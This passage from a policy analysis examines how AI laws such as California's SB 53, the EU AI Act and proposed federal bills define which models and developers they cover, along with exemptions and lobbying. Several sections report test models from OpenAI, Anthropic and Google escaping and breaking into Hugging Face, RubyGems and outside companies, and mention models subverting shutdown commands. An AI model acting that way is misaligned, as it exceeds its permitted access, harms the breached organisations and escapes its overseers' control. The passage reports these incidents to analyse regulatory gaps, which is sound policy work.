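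Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draw up new safety plans, and LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which include wider incident reporting. Until the legislature acts on them, SB 53 will still not require a developer to report an incident in which a test model does the same thing.

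## Definition by developer, capability or official designation

Legislators who think 10^26 FLOP is the wrong threshold can change it, or they can define coverage by something other than training. A developer-based definition covers companies by their size, for example their revenue or research spending. A capability-based definition covers models by what they can do. Under official designation, a public authority decides case by case which models the law covers. Lawmakers have tried all of these, usually alongside a compute threshold.

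### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for a developer-based definition in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They accept that laws often need a proxy, but they think training compute is a bad one and getting worse. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and performs better when it has more time to reason. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed that month, would almost certainly not have covered it.

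They also list questions about compute thresholds that legislators have mostly left open. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, do the repeated operations count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its use count as training? If a covered model designs a more efficient successor that stays below the threshold, does the law cover the successor? States could answer these questions differently, and the same model would then be a frontier model in one state but not in another.

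Their deeper objection is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model. A skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons could work with a weaker model that has that knowledge.

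Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. American law regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. It approves drugs one at a time, because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier through anything its maker does later.

Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on developing general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have to report regularly on dangerous abilities in any system it was training, storing or selling. Nobody would have to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one, and the duty would extend to models still in testing, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

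### What a company test misses

A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks, for example by counting banks under common control together. The trick would also be obvious because so few companies build frontier models. SB 53 counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates. Their argument is weaker for partnerships in which an independent investor pays for the computing, because the cost appears in another company's accounts.

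Small firms with strong models are a harder problem. If dangerous abilities become cheap, a spending test will miss most of the firms that have them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer". Restrictions on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but still want special rules for the leading companies, where they expect some risks to appear first. That is a good reason to have a company test, but it makes the test useful for learning about new dangers early rather than for containing them later.

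Revenue can also have little to do with risk. A retailer may earn billions from groceries, while a laboratory with billions from investors but no product has no revenue. Research spending is closer to what legislators worry about, but it is harder to check because accounting rules define revenue, while a company has more freedom to decide which of its engineers are doing AI research.

### Revenue and spending tests in the states

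Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed replacing the compute threshold with a company-size test. California's legislature instead kept the threshold and added a size test, which could only reduce the law's coverage.

An earlier version of SB 53 was closer to their idea. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the July text defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained at least one general model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The developer's duties also applied to its other general models, including much smaller ones. It could leave a model out of its safety protocol if the model posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to explain how it made such exclusions.

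The committee then proposed a revenue test of $100 million, to spare startups. By September the figure was $500 million, and the bill no longer covered models below the compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists both changes among amendments meant to address opponents' concerns. Dropping those models probably mattered more, because the July text would have covered the many Claude models that McCandlish puts below 10^26 FLOP if Anthropic had trained even one model above that threshold.

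Under the final law, revenue determines how much a frontier developer must disclose. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less can publish a short transparency report on a new model that gives a website, a contact, the release date, the supported languages and formats, the intended uses and any general restrictions. The report does not have to mention the model's dangers. Only developers with more revenue must publish a risk framework, summarise their risk assessments at release and report on risks from models they use internally.

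The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue jumps from $50 million to $600 million in one year has the full duties only from the following January.

SB 1047 would have covered more kinds of business than SB 53. It had no revenue test, and it would have required operators of large computing clusters to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. SB 53 places no duties on cluster operators.

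New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The amended Act instead uses annual revenue above $500 million, as California's law does. A 2025 Michigan bill, House Bill 4668, relied on spending like the original RAISE Act, with a main threshold of $100 million over the previous twelve months. The choice between spending and revenue matters most for a laboratory that sells nothing, because only a spending test would treat it as a large developer from its first expensive training run.

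### Capability and designation in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses the 10^25 threshold as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation points out that this definition is relative to the leading models, so it changes as they improve.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII tells it to consider seven things:

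- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU's market, presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access;
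- the number of registered end users.

Only the entry on benchmarks and evaluations directly measures how well a model performs. The first three entries describe what went into the model, and the last two describe its popularity. Popularity matters because a flaw in a widely used model can harm many businesses at once, even if the model is no more capable than its rivals.

Under these criteria, the Commission could designate a sparse model trained with 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP if it performed like a leading model. The provider could ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold yet.

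California has no equivalent. Under SB 53, no official can bring a model trained with less than 10^26 operations into the law, whatever tests show it can do. The working group of academics and policy experts that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 had pointed to Annex XIII as a source of flexibility, and recommended that policymakers be able to change the metrics as well as the thresholds.

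### Why capability is hard to use as a trigger

Schuett rated definitions by capability as practicable, but a developer can apply such a definition only after testing the model. Dangerous abilities usually arise during training, which Ball and Ramakrishnan argue is when they are hardest to measure. A law that applied only once a developer had found a dangerous ability would also give developers a reason not to look for it. That would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks.

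Legislators can reduce this problem by using size or compute to decide who must run tests, and the test results to decide what else those companies must do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with industry. This would give the states a common standard, but developers would still be unsure when training starts whether a model will meet the definition.

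### The superintelligence bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that defines artificial superintelligence mainly by capability. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions. The first covers a system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers a system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

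The comparison with humans does not specify which humans, how many tasks or what kind of test. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a bar exam in 2023, and later models do better than most adults on many written tasks. If the standard is an average adult, the ban may cover products already on sale, and the magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise existing AI. The ban would apply only after someone had built what the sponsors want to prevent if the standard is the best expert in every field. The wording on easy modification is also a problem, because a developer would have to know what other people could do with its model.

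Nobody could safely test whether a system can disempower humanity, so officials would have to infer it from narrower abilities. *Reason* reports that the bill also targets systems with listed "precursor" traits. The sponsors' summary gives two examples of dangerous capabilities that a new federal agency would ensure are removed: subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks.

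Subverting a shutdown command is easier to define as a capability than carrying out an unauthorised cyberattack, because an engineer can order a model to stop and see whether it does. The rule would still need to specify the test conditions and the acceptable failure rate, since a model might resist once in a thousand contrived trials. Authorisation, by contrast, depends on how the model is used. A model needs much the same skills to find security flaws at a hospital's request as to break into the hospital.

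The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison, so a court could well strike down vague wording under the 1926 ruling that Schuett cites. The bill would pause advanced development until the new agency had clear rules. Those rules could supply the missing detail if Congress gave the agency power to define the terms.

### Designation without published criteria

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export control powers to order Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to one model, Fable 5. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, the Trump administration was worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos class of models, which includes Fable 5. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

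An order like this can take effect immediately and does not accidentally cover harmless models, but other developers cannot tell from it whether their models will be next. The European Commission must apply the criteria in Annex XIII, and a provider can ask it to reconsider, whereas Congress has exempted US export control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review. The Institute calls the result a de facto licensing regime and sees it as a reason for Congress to legislate.

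### Who may revise the definition

Any numerical threshold in an AI law will probably need changing, so the power to change it affects coverage almost as much as the threshold itself.

| Law | Who can revise the definition | Limit on the power |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council can veto |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, by yearly regulation | A new Board of Frontier Models had to approve |
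| SB 53, July 2025 text | The Attorney General, by yearly regulation | Could not add smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, without a new law |
| SB 53 as enacted | Only the legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The ordinary legislative process |

The EU's Act requires the Commission to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Under California's more cautious July text, an Attorney General who concluded that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk could only send the legislature a proposal. The September amendments removed the power to make regulations altogether.

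The California Department of Technology's first recommendations, due by January 2027, must cover the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The factors the department lists as ones it must weigh include whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the definition is to use, and whether outsiders can verify whether the law applies. These three factors favour definitions based on compute and revenue over a capability test, which does badly on all of them, although the Assembly committee expected the department to be free to recommend one. The department must also align its advice with any definition in federal law, as far as that suits the purposes of SB 53.

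### California's 2026 review

The department took public comments until 1 June 2026. It had not filed its report by August, according to California's official tracking page, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that deciding which companies to cover is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

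The separate review that California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered in September moved faster, and the Government Operations Agency published its report in November. Newsom announced four main proposals besides wider incident reporting. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage of a model's development. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

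Two of these proposals raise new questions of definition. One would set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, this means compute and revenue would no longer help decide who is covered. The proposal may mean only companies that build frontier models, but a bill would have to specify this.

The announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". If a statute used those words, a developer could have one engineer approve each step and argue that the cap did not apply. Employers can make the same argument about hiring software, and California's privacy agency responded by defining what a human reviewer must know and do.

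### Federal drafting after Loper Bright

A federal law on frontier models would face limits on agency power that do not bind California or the EU. Until 2024, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. A related rule, the major questions doctrine, requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) examines how the ruling and the major questions doctrine affect the choice of a definition.

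If Congress regulated "highly capable AI models" without defining the term, an agency might set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and a developer might sue. The judge would no longer have to accept the agency's threshold merely because it was reasonable. The judge's own interpretation could then stand until Congress amended the law, which would be a problem because the technology changes every few months.

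The Court still allows Congress to expressly give an agency the power to define a term. Judges then mainly check whether the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly. A drafter who wants an adjustable threshold should therefore write the first number into the statute, authorise a named agency to change it by regulation, and list the factors the agency must consider. SB 1047 had roughly this design under state law. A bare instruction to keep the definition current would be risky, because a company could argue that a large extension of coverage was a major question that Congress had not clearly delegated to the agency.

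### Combined tests

Most recent proposals combine several tests. Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies it would cover.

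The size test addresses David Sacks's complaint about the burden on small firms, and the lower compute threshold should cover most of the Claude models that California's threshold misses. Counting research spending as an alternative to revenue extends the test to laboratories with no customers. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

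The table applies four tests to four invented companies. The column for Ball and Ramakrishnan uses their sample figure of $1 billion.

| Company | SB 53 | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Anthropic | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with $10 billion in AI revenue, a $5 billion research budget and no model above 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory with no revenue, a $1.5 billion research budget and an unreleased model at 2 × 10^26 | Light duties | Covered | Covered | Probably not before release |
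| Retailer with $50 billion in sales, a $300 million AI budget and a general model at 2 × 10^26 behind its shopping assistant | Full duties | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Startup with a $30 million budget and a model at 5 × 10^24 that is unusually good at hacking | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Only if the Commission designates the model |

Anthropic's test works well for the first two companies. The retailer illustrates the problem with relying on research budgets, since its model exceeds the laboratory's only in public reach and may be just as capable. The startup meets none of the automatic tests, so only an official with the power to designate could include it.

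Anthropic also kept much of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, including the requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury. Even a developer that met all its size tests would therefore probably not have to report an escape like the one at Hugging Face.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, largely follows the state definitions but adds a revenue threshold for "frontier developers". California applies its revenue test only to "large" frontier developers. The federal bill would presumably exempt smaller developers from even the short notice and incident reports that California requires of them.

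A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six tests of scale: valuation, capital raised, research spending, AI revenue, training compute and number of employees. It also requires the company to control a system with frontier capabilities. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser, describes a similar measure in which a new commission would set the capability threshold. If meeting any one of the scale tests is enough, a long list makes the law harder to avoid. The capability requirement then excludes some companies, and how many depends on where the commission sets the threshold.

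The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's federal proposal specified the override of state laws far more fully than the threshold definitions or the methods for measuring them. Congress could pass such a law and displace California's 10^26 threshold before anyone had decided what would replace it.

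## Exemptions for whole categories, and the evidence on lobbying

Thresholds and lists of uses sort systems one at a time, but legislators can also exempt a whole category, even if the systems in it meet the law's definition of AI. The EU's AI Act exempts military and national security systems, research and testing, much open-source software, and many products that went on sale before its requirements took effect.

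### Military, defence and national security

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption covers private contractors as well as ministries.

National governments wanted most of this exclusion. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems. The Council added defence and national security in December 2022, but Parliament's June 2023 version excluded only military systems. The journalism group Investigate Europe reported in January 2025, based on internal Council documents, that France had led the push for the broader exclusion. Negotiators settled the wording in the last stages of their talks, according to Vogiatzoglou's Verfassungsblog article *The AI Act National Security Exception*.

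The argument for the exclusion is mainly about who has the power to legislate. *Recital 24* states that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. This reasoning justifies excluding armies better than excluding security services, because the law of armed conflict hardly regulates how a government watches its own residents.

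If an intelligence service hires a firm to score residents on how likely they are to commit a terrorist attack, neither the service nor the firm has any duties under the Act. The same software would normally be a high-risk system if the police used it to predict crimes, and that use would be illegal if the software relied on profiling alone.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a company that sells one system to both the army and the police must comply with the Act, and an army system that the police borrow comes under the Act while they use it. A system sold to the police leaves the Act's scope when someone uses it for national security. National security is hard to distinguish from the public security that police protect, since a bomb plot threatens both, and the government using the system initially decides which applies. Vogiatzoglou notes that the EU's Court of Justice has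 applied EU rules where a state makes private firms carry out its security measures in a field that EU law touches. A similar ruling in future could narrow the exclusion.

### Research and testing before release

Article 2 of the Act has two exclusions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers any research, testing or development on AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", except testing in real-world conditions.

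The Council wrote broad exclusions for research and development into its 2022 text. Parliament's 2023 version explicitly excluded testing, except in real-world conditions. The legislators justify the exclusions in Recital 25 by the freedom of science and the need to support innovation. The exclusions also cover companies' work on future products. The Act still applies to AI systems that a laboratory merely uses in its research, such as a chatbot for summarising papers.

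A university that builds software to guess people's political views from their faces, purely to find out whether this is possible, can rely on the research exclusion. Data protection law still applies to the photographs. As long as the software stays in the laboratory, excluding it from the Act removes little protection.

The exclusion may still protect scientists less than they expect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish models or code alongside their papers, on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, may be liable under the Act. A doctoral student who posts an exam-marking model could therefore have duties that a company privately testing a far more capable model does not have.

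### Models that escaped from tests

OpenAI models that were unreleased and under test broke into Hugging Face, and SB 53 did not require the company to report the incident. Anthropic said one of its models had entered three outside organisations during testing. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September 2026 that a Gemini model had done much the same to three companies.

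Several lawyers think the exclusion for testing puts such incidents outside the Act. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it a stretch to say that a developer puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Küsters, of the German think tank Centre for European Policy, reaches the same conclusion in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* about the duty to report serious incidents, which applies to models on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

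Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the difficulty comes from the Act's origin as product legislation. Its main concepts are placing a product on the market and putting it into service, and neither has happened in the ordinary sense when a model gets out of a test.

A company may also use an unreleased model in its own work. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that this often brings the model under the Act. The steps are these:

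- The Act covers providers who put an AI system into service, and its definition of that phrase includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
- For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing on the market. This seems to leave out a model that never goes on sale.
- Companies that use a model internally usually build it into a system with tools and permissions. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its maker puts such a system into service.
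- The Commission's 2025 guidelines also list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

On this reading, the exclusion for testing ends as soon as a company starts to use the model, even if only its own staff have access. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, accepts that testing before any use is probably outside the Act. So his argument would bring a model under the Act if it was already writing code for OpenAI's European staff when it escaped, but not if it had only been tested.

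The Commission has given two reasons why the Act could apply anyway. One is that, as it told Soares, the duty to manage systemic risks runs "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the large pre-training run. This is convincing if the developer goes on to sell the model, because it must have assessed the risks properly beforehand, but weaker if the developer abandons the model after the accident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can simply say they have shut a model down and are using another.

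An official who spoke to Euronews anonymously gave the other reason. The Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, the official said, but if a model escapes "and then it has an impact on the EU market", the Act becomes enforceable. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is sensible as policy, but the exclusion in Article 2 depends on what the provider has done with the model and does not mention where the damage occurs.

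The exception for real-world testing does not help the Commission, even though Hugging Face's servers were real, because it covers planned trials and nobody planned the escape. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which a provider runs outside the laboratory to gather data.

The Commission's case is stronger for models that were already on sale when they went wrong, because the exclusion covers only the time before release. The Commission may also have acted on the wider reading before. According to Soares, it has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a May 2026 incident in which models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code.

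In October the Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No court has ruled on whether the incidents count as such a failure.

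### Open-source systems and models

If a developer publishes an AI system under a free and open-source licence, the system falls outside the Act, except where it is high-risk, banned, or subject to the transparency rules of Article 50, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. This exclusion removes few obligations, because the Act would impose almost none on the remaining systems anyway.

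The exemption for general-purpose models matters more. Under Article 53(2), the maker of a free and open-source model does not have to write the technical documentation that authorities can request, or prepare information for companies that build the model into their products. A shop that builds such a model into a customer assistant gets whatever the maker chose to publish. The duties on copyright and training content still apply. Models with systemic risk do not qualify, so a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP can be exempt only if its maker rebuts the presumption of systemic risk.

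GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and others asked for lighter rules on open-source software in a joint paper in July 2023. A month earlier, Parliament had exempted open-source components but expressly kept foundation models under its rules. The final Act gave open-source foundation models a partial exemption.

The legislators justify the exemption in recital 102 by saying that open software and models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. Outsiders can also examine a published model directly, which makes up for some of the missing documentation. The objection is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and that those people can train it, for little money, to stop refusing requests.

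Any company can enter this exemption by publishing its model, but it must give up control of the product. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also define "free and open-source" strictly, excluding licences that forbid commercial use or make very large companies ask permission. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so publishing the weights did not qualify the model for the exemption.

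### Existing systems and the postponement

Article 111 of the Act exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Makers of general-purpose models sold before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to ITM (2025), a law institute at the University of Münster.

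The argument for such a clause is that a company should not have to rebuild a lawful product because the law has changed. But the protection has no end date for private users. If the bank starts using its credit scorer in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties will never apply to the scorer. Banks update the weights in such formulas with data on recent loans. It is unclear whether this counts as a significant design change, though the bank would presumably say that the formula had stayed the same.

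In July 2026 the European Union clarified that a company that lawfully sold even one copy of a hiring tool before the cut-off may keep selling the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design stays the same.

The same law postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators explained in a recital that the technical standards, guidance and national enforcement authorities were late. The Commission had proposed to tie the start to the arrival of the standards, with those two dates as the latest possible. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that the Council and Parliament chose fixed dates instead.

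The two clauses turn a delay into a lasting exemption. The cut-off for existing systems used to be 2 August 2026 and now moves with the start of the duties. Hiring tools and credit scorers that reach the market in the extra 16 months will be exempt for as long as their makers do not change the design. The cut-off for AI in lifts or medical devices moves by two years. Companies therefore have a reason to sell the first copy of a new product before the cut-off, even if the product is not quite ready.

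The 2026 law also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, because manufacturers faced overlapping rules. A robot's AI safety component will instead follow the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add requirements to that law that protect people to a consistent level, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, there will be a gap in the rules for factory robots, which the legislators said they wanted to avoid.

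### The lobbying record on general-purpose models

Companies had an obvious interest in many of these provisions, but this does not prove that the companies caused them. The best-documented case concerns the rules on general-purpose models.

In June 2023 *Time* magazine published documents obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests, including a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. The company wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but accepted that people could use the model for high-risk purposes. It objected to a proposal that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, and argued that a duty to label such output would be enough. The version that Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not contain the proposal.

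OpenAI asked for a specific change and the change followed, which is stronger evidence than most claims about lobbying have. Its objection was also sound, because a rule of that kind would have put a program that drafts birthday greetings under the same duties as one that rejects job applicants. Boine and Rolnick, who had no product at stake, also concluded that the high-risk duties fit general-purpose models badly. Parliament then imposed separate duties on the makers of these models, so OpenAI's products did not escape regulation.

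In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. Reuters reported that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. They made the use-based argument that the risks lie in applications of AI and that the Act should regulate those rather than the technology.

Press reports linked the French position to Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring, and the German one to Aleph Alpha. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly argued that the Act should regulate products, not models. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was one of the company's advisers. His role shows that Mistral had access to the government, but not what the government would have done without him, because a government that wants a national AI industry has its own reasons to oppose rules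 on it.

The three governments mostly lost. The final Act has binding rules for models, enforced by fines, and President Macron criticised the deal within days. The governments may have influenced details such as the partial exemption for open-source models. It suits Mistral, which had released a free model that September, but GitHub and Hugging Face had also asked for lighter treatment. When Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, some members of the European Parliament complained that it had presented itself as Europe's independent alternative to the American companies.

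The postponement came closer to what companies had requested. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. Within days, a spokesman ruled out any pause. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay, and the legislators granted 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 for AI in products. But the standards were late, and the Commission would have struggled to enforce duties that no standard explained. Either the companies or the missed deadlines may have changed the Commission's mind, and the published documents don't show which.

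### Amendments to California's laws

Legislators sometimes say where an amendment came from. In August 2024 Scott Wiener amended SB 1047, which Newsom later vetoed, and said he had accepted a number of changes that Anthropic proposed. This is good evidence of influence because the person who made the changes gave the reason for them.

The evidence that lobbying shaped SB 53 is less clear. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 to ask that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed up to the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The enacted law has a much narrower provision, under which a state office may recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict, and a developer may then follow those instead. Avoiding duplicate reports is a sensible aim, so drafters could have included the provision without OpenAI's influence.

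The Assembly committee's list of the September amendments, which included a higher revenue test, does not link each change to a particular company. Anthropic endorsed the bill the same month. A company may support a law that covers it because the law is reasonable or because it places little burden on the company, so such support is poor evidence of either.

### Studies of company influence

Researchers have studied influence on AI policy with three main methods, and each measures something short of influence itself.

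The simplest way to measure lobbying is to count contacts with officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. Companies clearly had far more opportunity to persuade officials. The count does not include meetings with junior staff, who do much of the drafting, or measure whether anybody changed their mind.

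*AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) compared what different groups told the EU in its public consultations. Every type of group supported some regulation. Businesses worried less about AI's dangers and preferred looser rules than the others, and the difference was larger in countries with strong AI industries. The paper shows what companies wanted, but it does not trace the consultation answers into the text of the Act.

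Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry gains influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 direct advocacy and 10 influence over academic research. These informed opinions are useful for deciding where to look for industry influence, but an expert who expects companies to shape the agenda will probably attribute to them a change that had another cause.

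Comparing texts gives more direct evidence of how lobbying affects legislation. In 2013 the LobbyPlag project compared amendments to the EU's draft data protection law with lobbyists' papers and found passages that members of Parliament had copied almost word for word, including from Amazon and eBay. The copying proves where the wording came from, but members may have copied it because they thought it was right.

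A convincing case that lobbying influenced legislation therefore needs a dated request, a later change that closely matches it, and either an official's admission or the absence of any other good reason for the change. For SB 1047, there is an official's admission. OpenAI's 2022 paper made a request that closely matches a later change, but there was another good reason for that change. Pressure for the national security exclusion is also well documented, and most of it came from governments.

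### Telling a repair from an erosion

A reader can judge an exemption without knowing who asked for it, since a company may request a sound correction and an honest drafter may create a loophole. Three questions are enough for most cases, and the answer to the first determines how much the other two matter.

One question is whether the exempted case poses the harm that the law names. If it doesn't, as with a city phone whose face-unlocking feature stays off, the exemption corrects the law, and it hardly matters how many people use it. If it does, the exemption weakens the law, and the remaining questions are about how quickly.

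A firm covered by a law may be able to move itself into an exemption. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian study such moves in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and call them "avoision", meaning conduct between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. They sort the moves by whether a firm tries to stay out of the EU AI Act's scope, qualify for an exemption, or fall into a category with lighter duties. An exemption will grow if firms can enter it by relabelling their products, but will stay about the same size if it depends on a fact they cannot change.

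If the beneficiary of an exemption decides whether it applies and nobody checks, mistakes will mostly favour the beneficiary. Registration, as for systems that use the exemption in Article 6(3), at least lets an outsider find the decision.

| Carve-out | Does the case pose the named harm? | Can a covered party move in? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's phones | No, while the feature stays off | Hardly, given the four conditions | The department, in writing |
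| National security | Yes, the surveillance is the same | Yes, by how a government describes its purpose | That government, subject to the courts |
| Testing before release | Yes, if the model can reach real systems | Yes, by keeping a model in testing | The developer, until the Commission or a court disagrees |
| Open-source models | Sometimes | Yes, but only by giving the model away | The developer, and the Commission can designate a model |
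| Existing high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, by selling one unit before the cut-off | The provider, who judges whether a change is significant |
| Machinery | Yes, but another law is to cover it | No, it depends on the kind of product | The legislators |

By this test, the clause for existing systems is the clearest erosion in the Act. The harm is unchanged, one early sale is enough to qualify, and the seller decides whether a later change counts. The machinery exemption would be a repair if the replacement rules arrive on time. The national security exemption also fails the test, but member states would reply that the EU never had the power to regulate national security, and the test's three questions do not address that argument.

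Assessing the SB 53 revenue test takes some judgement. A small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large developer's, so the test may exempt dangerous models. But a company cannot easily keep its revenue below $500 million while selling a successful product, and its accounts can be checked. The test leaves a real gap, but avoidance is unlikely to widen it much.

A narrower exclusion for testing would address the harm without burdening ordinary research. It could end when a system under test gains access to someone else's computers without permission, whether or not the developer intended it. The developer would then have to report the event, while a university whose model never left its own machines would have nothing to report. Küsters suggests clarifying the reporting duty through the code of practice, guidance or a dedicated mechanism. These are quicker than legislation, but a company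 could still ask the Court of Justice whether the Commission may read into Article 2 a limit that the legislators did not write.
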